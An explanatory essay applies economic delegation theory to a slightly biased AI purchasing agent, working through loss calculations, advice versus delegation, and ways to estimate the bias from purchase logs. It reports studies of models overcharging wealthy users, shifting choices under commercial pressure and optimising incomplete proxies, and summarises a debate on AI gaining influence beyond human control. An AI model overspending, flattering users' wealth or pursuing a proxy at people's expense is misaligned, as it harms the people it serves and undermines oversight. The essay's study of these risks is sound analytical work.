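# Allocating Decision Authority Between Humans and Biased AI Agents

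## Who decides, and what a slightly biased AI is

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies when a person with the right to make a decision should hand it to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Economists have worked on it since the 1970s, thinking of chief executives who delegate to middle managers or politicians who delegate to policy advisors. The same question now comes up with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An AI agent may have processed every price list and usage log relevant to a purchase, while the person it buys for has read none. If the agent also tends to spend a little more than she would, she has to work out how much of the decision to let it make.

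People already face this choice. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, November 2026) reports that companies can give AI agents a budget and rules for choosing software on Amazon's marketplace for business customers. OpenAI offers personal agents called Dots and gives some of them less freedom to act. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

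### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an AI purchasing agent that can choose how much to spend on each of a long run of purchases. The right amount for each purchase is between $0 and $10,000, and before anyone investigates, every amount in that range is equally likely. The AI knows the right amount, but its manager doesn't. However, the AI always prefers to spend $1,000 more than is right. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is $10,000, this bias is 0.1.

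The manager's loss on a purchase is the square of the gap between what the company spends and what it should have spent. A $1,000 mistake gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01, and a $2,000 mistake gives a loss of 0.04, four times as much. Underspending and overspending by the same amount give the same loss. The square root of the average loss is easier to interpret because it gives a typical error in dollars. Much of the delegation literature also assumes a uniform state, quadratic losses and a constant bias, as Ball and Gao (2024) note in *Benefiting from Bias*.

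A finance department might object to using the squared loss. Over 100 purchases, an AI that always adds $1,000 overspends by $100,000. A manager who knows nothing and spends $5,000 every time will overspend about as often as she underspends, and her total will typically be within about $29,000 of the right one. Her errors partly cancel in the total, but the squared loss penalizes each one separately. That makes it the better measure if the company needs each purchase to be the right size, though someone responsible only for the year's total would want a different one.

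The *principal* is the person or organisation whose goals the decision should serve, and who initially holds the right to decide. In the purchasing example, that is the manager, acting for the company. The choice of principal matters because an AI can serve its operator faithfully and still harm everyone else, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?*. The example ignores effects on people outside the company.

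The *agent* is the party that may be given the decision, and it has information the principal lacks. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for any system that acts in pursuit of goals. In either usage, talk of what an AI "prefers" is shorthand. Korinek and Balwit treat a goal as a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve, useful when it helps predict what the entity will do next. The arithmetic below doesn't require the AI to have desires, so if an AI reliably spends $1,000 too much, we treat that as its preference.

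The best action depends on the *state*, a fact the principal doesn't know. In the example, the state is the right amount to spend. For a doctor, it might be whether a treatment works.

The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the action the agent prefers and the action the principal would prefer given the same information. An AI that overspends even with the correct figures is biased, and more information about the purchase won't help. If it overspends only because it has the wrong invoice, it has made an error that the correct invoice would fix. In the example, b = 0.1.

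*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the recognised right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but if she is poorly informed she will often approve the proposal for fear of picking something worse. A manager who signs every purchase order without being able to tell whether a $6,000 order should have been $5,000 has formal authority but little real authority. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI decision-support system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can likewise acquire real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions.

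An upward bias in an AI buyer is plausible. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on recommending flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 simulated users, who made identical requests but differed in wealth and other circumstances. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. That alone does not establish a bias, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge, because wealthy people may well want a better seat. Requests for the cheapest flight provide stronger evidence. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, from the same inventory. The wealthy users could have had the $128 selection, so the model exceeded what they asked for by at least $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the gap was about $20. A purchasing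 department could not use any of these figures as its own b, because the users were simulated and the requests were one-off. But the bias is in the same direction as in the example, and its size evidently depends heavily on the system.

### Five ways to share the decision

The manager has five arrangements to choose from, running from keeping the whole decision to giving all of it away.

1. **Decide alone.** She picks an amount on the basis of what she knows and ignores the AI.
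2. **Take advice.** The AI recommends an amount and she decides. If the advice costs nothing to give and she cannot verify it, economists call it *cheap talk*.
3. **Delegate within limits.** The AI decides, but only from a list or range of actions that she permits, its *delegation set*. A spending cap is the simplest kind. The range the AI may choose from without asking is its *discretion*. Amazon's budget-and-rules arrangement belongs here.
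4. **Delegate subject to veto.** The AI proposes, and she can reject the proposal and fall back on a default, such as buying nothing. ChatGPT's Wallet is close to this. It lets users complete purchases with their approval, as Ortiz (2026) describes in *Dots opens up*.
5. **Delegate fully.** The AI spends what it likes.

Advice would seem clearly better if the AI did not adjust its recommendations, because the manager knows that b is $1,000 and could subtract it from the number the AI gives her. But an AI that favors the higher spend and can foresee the deduction will add another $1,000 to its recommendation. Once she expects that too, she can no longer trust an exact figure.

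### When it would not matter who decides

One influential line of alignment research starts from the assistance game, a setting without this difficulty, in which a human and an AI work towards one shared payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this as a two-player game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is.

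In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot isn't told how much she values each kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot took that as a sign that she wanted paperclips and made 90, they would be worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but if the robot responds by making 50 of each, its output is worth 50. Because the two earn the same reward, both benefit when she shows her preferences and the robot learns them.

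The human has the private information in that game and the AI has it in the purchasing example, but the allocation problem comes from the AI's bias rather than from this difference. If b is zero in the purchasing example, the AI gains nothing by shading its report, so it reports the right amount and the manager spends it. She gets the same result whether she takes advice, keeps a veto or delegates fully, and a cap could only prevent the right amount from being spent. Authority then matters only through who has the information and who makes mistakes. Once b is 0.1, the arrangements produce different results, so the manager has a reason to choose between them.

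Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that human agents in economics have their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI arises entirely from missing information, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. Korinek and Balwit describe three steps that can go wrong. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn the goal into the right actions. An AI can emerge from this process with a slightly wrong objective. The flight requests look like an example, because the users had said what they wanted. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted "cheapest" relative to what the user could comfortably afford, which would be a misunderstanding rather than a competing aim. That distinction matters for repairing the system, but b measures the gap in both cases for a manager who has to decide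 today whether to let the system buy.

Delegation theory, which addresses such a gap, began with Bengt Holmström's 1977 Stanford thesis and *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Another part of the thesis went into Holmstrom (1979), on motivating an agent through pay. In the general version of delegation theory, presented by Alonso and Matouschek (2008) in *Optimal delegation*, the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens and controls only which decisions the agent may make. This suits AI systems, because pay does not motivate them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed adviser with different preferences conveys only coarse information. Aghion and Tirole added the two kinds of authority and the cost of becoming informed. *Friend or Foe* (2025) notes that economists have only recently turned to AI misalignment.

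### The basic rule

Take the two ends of the list, deciding alone and delegating fully. If the manager decides, her spend misses the right amount by some error that averages zero and has variance σ_H², so her expected loss is σ_H². If the AI decides, it spends the right amount, plus b, plus an error e of its own that averages zero and has variance σ_A². The manager's expected loss is then

E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + σ_A².

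The middle term vanishes because the AI's errors average zero. So the manager should delegate fully when

b² + σ_A² < σ_H²,

that is, when the squared bias plus the AI's error variance is below her own error variance.

Consider first a manager who knows nothing beyond the range. The best she can do is spend $5,000 every time. Her expected loss is the variance of a uniform distribution on the unit interval, 1/12 or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of $2,887. The AI knows the right amount, so σ_A² is zero and delegation costs her b² = 0.01, a typical error of $1,000. She delegates, and cuts her loss by 88 per cent. She would still come out ahead with any bias smaller than $2,887. (The 0.01 assumes that the AI can go above $10,000 when the right amount is over $9,000. If it can't, the loss falls to 0.0093, or $966, which is close enough to ignore.)

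Suppose the buyer is instead experienced, with a typical error of $800. Her expected loss is 0.08² = 0.0064, below the 0.01 she would suffer under delegation, so she keeps the decision. The AI's bias is still $1,000, which is less than the first buyer's typical error of $2,887 but more than the experienced buyer's, so whether an AI is "slightly biased" depends on who would otherwise decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that a principal does better to delegate than to communicate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Delegation is harder to justify in that setting because the principal would otherwise decide with the agent's advice, not without it.

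Because the terms add up as squares, a modest error on top of the AI's bias raises the total typical error by less than its own size. If the purchasing agent had a typical error of $600 on top of its $1,000 bias, the loss would be 0.01 + 0.0036 = 0.0136, a typical error of $1,166 rather than $1,600. An uneven bias causes a larger loss than a constant bias with the same average. An AI that adds nothing on half its purchases and $2,000 on the other half has an average bias of $1,000, but its average squared bias is 0.02, a typical error of $1,414. This matters for the flight experiment, where the overspending varied with the user.

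The rule covers one kind of decision at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that delegating every problem to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational even with significant misalignment if the agent is accurate enough. For example, many people let a financial advisor invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay.

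Herrmann and colleagues also object that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. The objection applies to this rule too. A buyer can estimate her own error from past purchases, at least where she later learned the right amount, but she isn't told b. If her typical error is $1,000 and she believes that b is $500, she will delegate. If b is really $1,500, her expected loss will be 0.0225, compared with 0.01 if she had decided herself.

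## Estimating how far the AI's objective differs

To use the basic rule, the manager needs three figures for the kind of purchase in question: how far the AI's spending is from the right amount on average, how much it varies around that average, and how large her own error typically is. The average gap is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what her particular company wants.

### Offset, taste and error

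Suppose the AI spends $1,000 too much on a purchase for a company. It may overspend for every customer, it may have spent what most companies would want when this one is thriftier, or it may have misread an invoice.

Write ω for the amount an average company would want to spend, and θ for the difference between this company's taste and the average. The right amount for the manager is then ω + θ. The AI spends ω + b₀ + e, where b₀ is an offset it applies to everyone and e is its random error, as in the basic rule. The gap is b₀ − θ + e, so her expected loss is

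(b₀ − θ)² + σ_A².

The bias b in the basic rule is therefore b₀ − θ. The purchasing agent's $1,000 bias could come from an $800 offset that applies to all customers and a company's preference for spending $200 less than average (θ = −$200). For a company that prefers to spend $800 more than average, the same AI would have no bias. Across all customers, if tastes average zero and have variance σ_θ², the expected loss is b₀² + σ_θ² + σ_A². A vendor could remove the offset entirely and still leave most customers with some bias, because a single setting cannot match every customer's taste.

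It helps to know how much of the bias comes from a mismatch between the AI's objective and the company's preferences, because telling the AI about the company's habits in a sentence might be enough to fix that part.

### What people expect an AI to choose

The simplest way to estimate b is to guess, but people guess badly. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, ran an experiment in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. The subjects first made nine choices for real money, such as how much to bet on a lottery or share with a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had chosen on average when told to decide for a busy user. They saw the model's exact instructions and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10 per cent of the true average.

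On average, subjects gave away 27 of 100 tokens and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, 57 per cent of them cooperated. They predicted that the AI would cooperate 51 per cent of the time, but its actual rate was 10 per cent. He and colleagues scored the average prediction for each problem from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched the AI's. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these are slightly too high, because the score ignores direction. In one lottery, people bet 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12.

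He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection. They also found self-projection, the tendency to expect the AI to choose as one would oneself. In eight of the nine problems, a subject whose own choice was 10 tokens higher than another's predicted an AI choice about 3.5 to 5 tokens higher. To check whether subjects were just repeating their earlier answers, the experiment included a sharing problem they had not faced themselves. Generous subjects still predicted a more generous AI. People who used AI often were no more accurate. In a follow-up in September 2025, 300 new subjects predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

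GPT-4o is an old model and had to answer without reasoning first, so the size of the first effect may not carry over to current systems. Self-projection is more likely to carry over, because if a thrifty manager and a lavish one both expect the same AI to share their tastes, at least one of them is wrong no matter how good the AI is.

He and colleagues build both mistakes into a model of delegation. A person believes that the AI will choose ω + r·b₀ + ρ·θ, where r is the share of the offset she anticipates and ρ is the share of her own taste that she projects onto it. Someone with correct beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0. If the offset varies from problem to problem and averages zero, she delegates when

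r²·E[b₀²] + (1 − ρ)²·θ² < min{σ_ω², c + σ_s²σ_ω²/(σ_s² + σ_ω²)}.

The left side is the loss she expects from the AI. The right side is the loss from the better of her two alternatives. She can act on general knowledge alone, in which case her expected loss is the variance of the state, σ_ω². Or she can study the problem at an attention cost c, which leaves her with a smaller loss that depends on the noise in what she learns, σ_s². Both kinds of projection reduce the left side without changing the right, so they can only make delegating more attractive to her.

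The effect on a purchasing decision can be large. With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, which are typical of the experiment, and the $1,000 bias split as above, the manager anticipates $120 of the $800 offset. She also expects the AI to share part of her thrift, so she sees only $120 of the $200 mismatch in taste and estimates b at $240. Based on that estimate, an experienced buyer with a typical error of $800 would hand the decision to the AI, and her expected loss would rise from 0.0064 to 0.01.

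An improvement in the AI can make the experienced buyer worse off. Suppose her own typical error is $800 and she anticipates half of any bias. If the AI's bias is $1,700, she believes it is $850 and keeps the decision. If an update lowers the bias to $1,500, she believes it is $750 and delegates, and her typical error rises to $1,500. He and colleagues prove that this can happen to anyone who underestimates the bias, but not to someone with correct beliefs about it.

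### How far instructions move the AI

A manager who knows that the AI overspends could tell it to be thriftier. *Behavioural feasible set* tested how readily language models change their recommendations when the business context changes. It used 20 scenarios, each with two defensible options. One option fitted the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and the other served a commercial aim. In one scenario, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each model faced every scenario 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

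The test counted a model as reversing if it favoured the vendor-consistent option when the wording was neutral but chose the commercial option more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Scenarios where it favoured the vendor-consistent option at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
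| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

The two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, share an architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. For the two commercial models, the rate of reversal varied by subject. Neither reversed on physical safety or honesty, but on harm to third parties GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku in 11 per cent.

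A second test asked the Llama models to rank five groups with competing claims on a business decision. Alignment training reduced the share of answers that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 per cent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 per cent. The weights on the five groups were almost as far from equal as before, so training had replaced one bias with another of similar size.

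*Behavioural feasible set* concludes that a customer can move a model only within limits set by its vendor, and that better prompting cannot widen them. The experiment supports a narrower claim. The added sentences described the company's situation, such as likely bankruptcy within months, but did not tell the model which option to choose, as a manager could. And a model that won't relax food safety because money is short may be doing what its users would want on reflection. The results do show that a manager cannot assume her circumstances will shift the AI's default, so she has to give the instruction and measure b again. When asked for the cheapest flight, some models still offered wealthy users more expensive seats, which suggests that even a direct instruction can leave part of an offset in place.

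### When a small difference in objectives is expensive

So far a small bias has meant a small loss. Many alignment researchers would object that an AI can have an objective very close to the right one and still do enormous damage by pursuing it hard.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an AI's objective omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The AI's objective, called a proxy, includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can. If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the AI can give up a bit more of it to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

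Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this causes severe harm. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or harmful, as happens when each extra unit of an attribute adds less welfare than the last. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of welfare, fully optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person below it. This holds however many attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits one such attribute.

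Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two at 1, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to raise revenue and engagement quality. As it reduces diversity and well-being to do so, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5, and someone who checked at that point would call the system a success. If it continues, revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

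The final loss in this version is modest because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses can occur only if some attributes can fall very far, and whether a real decision has such attributes depends on the decision.

The theorem does not apply to the purchasing example because the AI's target is a particular amount, $1,000 above the right one, and it stops there. Near the right amount, any smooth loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a small displacement adds little loss. If the AI instead treated more spending as always better, it would spend $10,000 every time. The expected loss would be 1/3, which corresponds to a typical error of $5,774, twice the typical error of a manager who knows nothing. Even this loss is bounded, because the AI can overspend by at most $10,000.

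A second attribute removes that protection. Suppose software also varies in security, the AI's objective ignores it, and the AI chooses products that fall short on security by 0.5 on the same scale. If the two losses add, the total is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, three times the loss from deciding blind. The bias estimated from the spending log would still be $1,000. So b has to measure how far the AI's choices are from the right ones on everything the manager cares about. The similarity of the two objectives on paper is a poor guide to that distance.

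Later work has both strengthened and qualified the objection. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can lead to bad behavior even if it omits nothing. In its main example, an agent has to pass through an undesirable intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. If the proxy rewards that state even slightly, the best policy under the proxy can be to stay there forever and never reach the goal.

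In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable AI to make a fixed, outcome-based objective safe. The designer needs to list many safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption only within groups of similar outcomes. Human preferences are far more regular than that, so the result probably overstates how much a designer has to specify.

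Marklund and colleagues also prove that a rough proxy can leave people better off than no AI, provided the AI is constrained to stay close to a harmless baseline. In their account, catastrophe results from the AI's competence, while random or simple behaviour is safe. A bias estimated on one version of an AI may therefore not hold for a successor that searches harder for ways to score well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, which makes any gain on the proxy a real gain. However, it is hard to get the AI to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy so that it always names the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

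### Can economic models say anything about this risk?

Economists who study agents whose goals differ from their principals' goals mostly report moderate losses. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treats that record as a reason for calm, in reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had argued that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than the goals people really have, until humans lose control over where society is heading. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, the extra gains that agents make because nobody can see everything they know and do. Economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better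 with stupid advisers. He thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different carries the burden of argument.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the literature provides little evidence either way. They asked Christiano, who did not expect unusual rents. In his account, the harm comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated, and agency models don't cover what agents do with their gains. An older scenario, in which an AI finds a disastrous way to achieve its assigned goal, depends on the principal not knowing that the disastrous action exists, but nearly all the models assume that she knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They note that research on optimal delegation assumes restrictions on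 an agent will hold, so it cannot show whether anyone could confine a powerful AI.

In the comments, Hanson objected that people could complain of brittle models and unrealistic assumptions in any field. He argued that human principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they consulted found such models uninformative, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson replied that this is also true of supply and demand models, which are still useful.

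Hanson's monarch is right to want clever advisers if their aims and available actions stay fixed. In the basic rule, a more capable AI has a smaller σ_A², so with b unchanged it is always the better delegate. But Carlier and Davidson have the stronger case on what the literature can prove, because assuming a complete list of actions in a model doesn't show that the list is complete. The purchasing manager can use delegation theory to decide what to do for a given b, but she needs other evidence to judge whether b captures everything that could go wrong.

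### A bias that someone can change

Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives to work around them, whereas AI developers decide what goals to train into a system. Korinek and Balwit point out this contrast but see it as one of degree. Parents and military leaders also try to shape what people want, and programmers often have to work around software they cannot change.

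A developer can therefore pay to reduce b. Suppose retraining would halve the purchasing agent's bias to $500, which lowers the loss under delegation from 0.01 to 0.0025. A manager who knows nothing was already delegating, so she gains 0.0075 per purchase. The experienced buyer, who was making her own decisions at a loss of 0.0064, now delegates and gains 0.0039.

Most companies can't retrain a commercial model themselves, but they can compare b across vendors before buying. Vendors also make updates that companies didn't request. These can change the model's default as well as its limits, so *Behavioural feasible set* recommends repeating the tests after every update.

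### Estimating b from a purchase log

If the company keeps a record of what the AI spent, or would have spent, the manager can estimate the AI's bias as follows.

1. Draw 100 past purchases of one kind at random. Purchases that somebody complained about would exaggerate the bias.
2. Ask a reviewer to work out the right amount for each from later evidence, such as how many software licences staff actually used. The reviewer should apply the company's own standards and should not see the AI's figure, which could pull the answer towards it.
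3. Subtract the right amount from the AI's spend and average the differences. Suppose the average is $1,000 and the differences have a standard deviation of $600.
4. Divide $600 by the square root of 100 to get a standard error of $60. The 95 per cent range for b is then about $880 to $1,120.
5. Have a second reviewer repeat some of the cases independently, to find out how much of the scatter is the reviewers' own.

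Given these figures, the manager who knows nothing can delegate, because even the top of the range, $1,120, is far below her typical error of $2,887. The experienced buyer should keep the decision, because the whole range is above her typical error of $800. With only 25 purchases, the range would have been about $750 to $1,250, which includes $800, so she could not have been sure whether to delegate.

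The second reviewer is needed because the log alone looks the same as in the earlier case, where the AI had a $600 error on top of its bias and so a typical error of $1,166. If two reviewers' figures for the same purchase differ with a standard deviation of about $849, each reviewer has a typical error of $849/√2, or $600. That accounts for all the scatter in the log, so the AI is making no errors beyond its bias, and the true loss is 0.01.

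She should also check whether the gap is the same for small and large purchases and for different suppliers. If the gap is zero for hardware and $2,000 for software, she has two kinds of decision with different biases, and applying the basic rule may lead her to delegate only the hardware. To find out how much of the gap is a mismatch in taste, she can run the same purchases again with a plain statement of what the company prefers. If the average gap falls from $1,000 to $800, the instruction has removed $200 of it, and she should use the remaining $800 from then on.

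A log of amounts doesn't show other kinds of damage, so the reviewer should also read the contracts for weak security, long lock-in periods and anything else the company would mind. Finding no serious fault in 100 contracts is only mildly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

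## Taking the AI's advice or handing it the decision

The basic rule compares a manager who decides alone with one who hands the decision over. Many managers would rather ask for the AI's recommendation and then decide themselves. An AI that expects them to deduct its bias will inflate its figure. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information still gets through.

### How advice loses detail

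Suppose the manager asks only whether the right amount is above or below $5,000. If she believes the answer, she will spend $2,500 after "low" and $7,500 after "high", the middle of each range. The AI is biased toward spending $1,000 more than the right amount. For a purchase that should cost $4,500, its target is $5,500, which is closer to $7,500 than to $2,500, so it answers "high". It gives the same answer for any purchase that should cost more than $4,000.

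Once the manager realises this, she takes "low" to mean $0 to $4,000 and "high" to mean $4,000 to $10,000, so she spends $2,000 after "low" and $7,000 after "high". The AI now does better by answering "high" from $3,500 upwards. As she keeps adjusting, the boundary moves to $3,250, then $3,125, and settles at $3,000.

At that point neither side gains by changing its strategy, which economists call an equilibrium. The manager spends $1,500 after "low" and $6,500 after "high", or 0.15 and 0.65 on the unit scale. If the right amount is $3,000, the AI's target of $4,000 is $2,500 away from both, so the AI is indifferent between the two answers. It prefers to answer "low" when the right amount is below $3,000 and "high" when it is above.

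To find the manager's loss, note that someone who spends the midpoint of a range of length ℓ has an expected squared error of ℓ²/12. The right amount falls in that range with probability ℓ, so each range contributes ℓ³/12:

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308.

That is a typical error of $1,756, which is smaller than the $2,887 error she would make by deciding without advice, but much larger than the $1,000 error that would result from letting the AI decide how much to spend.

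The AI also does badly, losing 0.0408, which is the manager's loss plus b². If it reported every amount accurately and she spent that amount, it would lose only 0.01. It would therefore gain from a binding promise to be accurate. Without one, it can do better on any particular purchase by exaggerating to a manager who trusts it.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium has this form: the adviser in effect divides the possible states into ranges and reports only which range the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.) In the purchasing example, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add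 up to more than 1 however small ℓ is. In general, N ranges fit only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1,

and the manager's loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the manager would lose with N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. Equilibria with fewer ranges also exist, including one in which the AI's messages are meaningless and the manager ignores them. Economists usually assume that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, in which advice is most useful to the manager.

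### Why delegation usually beats advice

The table shows the manager's typical error for several sizes of bias.

| Bias | Most ranges the AI can credibly report | Typical error with advice | Typical error with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7 | $575 | $100 |
| $500 | 3 | $1,262 | $500 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $1,756 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | 2 | $2,466 | $2,000 |
| $2,700 | 1 (no information) | $2,887 | $2,700 |
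| $3,000 | 1 (no information) | $2,887 | $3,000 |

The loss from delegation is b², so relying on advice adds a loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive for any N of 2 or more. As Ottaviani (2000) points out in *The Economics of Advice*, full delegation is therefore better in this example whenever advice carries any information. Advice stops being informative when b reaches 0.25, because two ranges no longer fit. Delegation is still better than deciding without the AI's information up to the basic rule's limit of $2,887, or a b of about 0.29. For example, an AI with a bias of $2,700 can't give the manager credible advice, but she should still let it decide.

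Dessein's theorem extends this result beyond the example by showing that delegation is better than taking advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Delegation is better when the bias b is small because its loss is b², while the loss from advice is about b/3. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

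The experienced buyer shows why the size of the conflict has to be judged against uncertainty. Suppose her own research narrows the right amount to a range $2,771 wide, which the AI also knows, with every amount in it equally likely. If she picks the middle, her typical error is again $800. The same calculations apply on this smaller scale, so advice is informative only if the bias is below a quarter of the range, or $693, and delegation helps only if the bias is below $800. The AI's $1,000 bias is above both limits, so she decides alone.

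Delegation works because it commits the manager to not deducting the $1,000. When she only takes advice, she always does what is best for her given what she has heard, and the AI responds by making its reports less precise. When she delegates, she overspends every time, but her spending reflects everything the AI knows. If she keeps trimming the AI's orders after delegating, though, the AI is effectively an adviser again and has the same reason to exaggerate.

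### When advice does better

Dessein's theorem assumes that the principal has no information of her own, knows the agent's bias, and cannot commit to a rule for responding to advice. Relaxing any of these assumptions can favour advice over delegation.

Suppose the manager could promise to spend $1,000 less than the AI recommends. An AI that anticipated this would recommend $2,000 too much to get its preferred amount. She would then overspend by $1,000, as under delegation, but she would do better if the AI didn't adjust its recommendation. She could also promise to follow its recommendations only up to a ceiling, which amounts to delegating within limits. Ottaviani observes that the best arrangement of that kind always does at least as well as advice without a promise.

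Not knowing the direction of the bias can also help. Ottaviani considers an adviser that is equally likely to favour $1,000 too much or $1,000 too little. If it recommends $5,000, the right amount is either $4,000 or $6,000, and the manager's best response is to spend $5,000. Because she spends what the AI recommends, it has no reason to exaggerate further to offset a deduction. Near the top and bottom of the scale she moderates extreme recommendations, which reduces her loss to b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.0087. This corresponds to a typical error of $931, slightly better than full delegation. If she knows only that the AI might be hostile, her problem is harder because she can't rely on this symmetry.

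Many purchasing decisions are yes-or-no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an agent who leans towards acceptance. With only two possible answers, the agent cannot exaggerate by degrees. If its bias is small, it recommends acceptance a little too often, and the principal follows the recommendation because the project is still likely enough to be good, so the outcome is the same as under delegation. If the principal has her own evidence, advice is strictly better than delegation, because the agent can convey how strong its evidence is and she can weigh that against hers.

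The standard model also assumes that the expert already has its information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert with authority over the decision finds out which action it prefers and takes it. An expert that only advises expects the principal to discount advice based on information about its own preferred action. In some settings this leads it to learn things that are equally useful to both of them, and advice then works better than delegation. The result is relevant to an AI agent that decides which suppliers and contracts to research.

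Random errors don't help advice in the same way. In another of Ottaviani's variants, the adviser knows the right amount with probability t and otherwise has a meaningless figure, and can't tell which it has. The comparison is the same as before, with b/t in place of b. With a $1,000 bias, the AI must be right more than 40 per cent of the time for its advice to carry any information.

### Do advisers really exaggerate strategically?

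*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. The experiment had 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager had to choose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations the manager and worker preferred the same project, and in the fourth their preferences were opposed. The workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted.

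The managers often kept the decision and relied on advice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that many managers in an earlier experiment by Lai and Lim also declined to delegate when delegating should have been the better choice. A dislike of lying may explain part of this. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think it matters more that a small share of managers take messages at face value, because even strategic workers can then benefit from using clear language.

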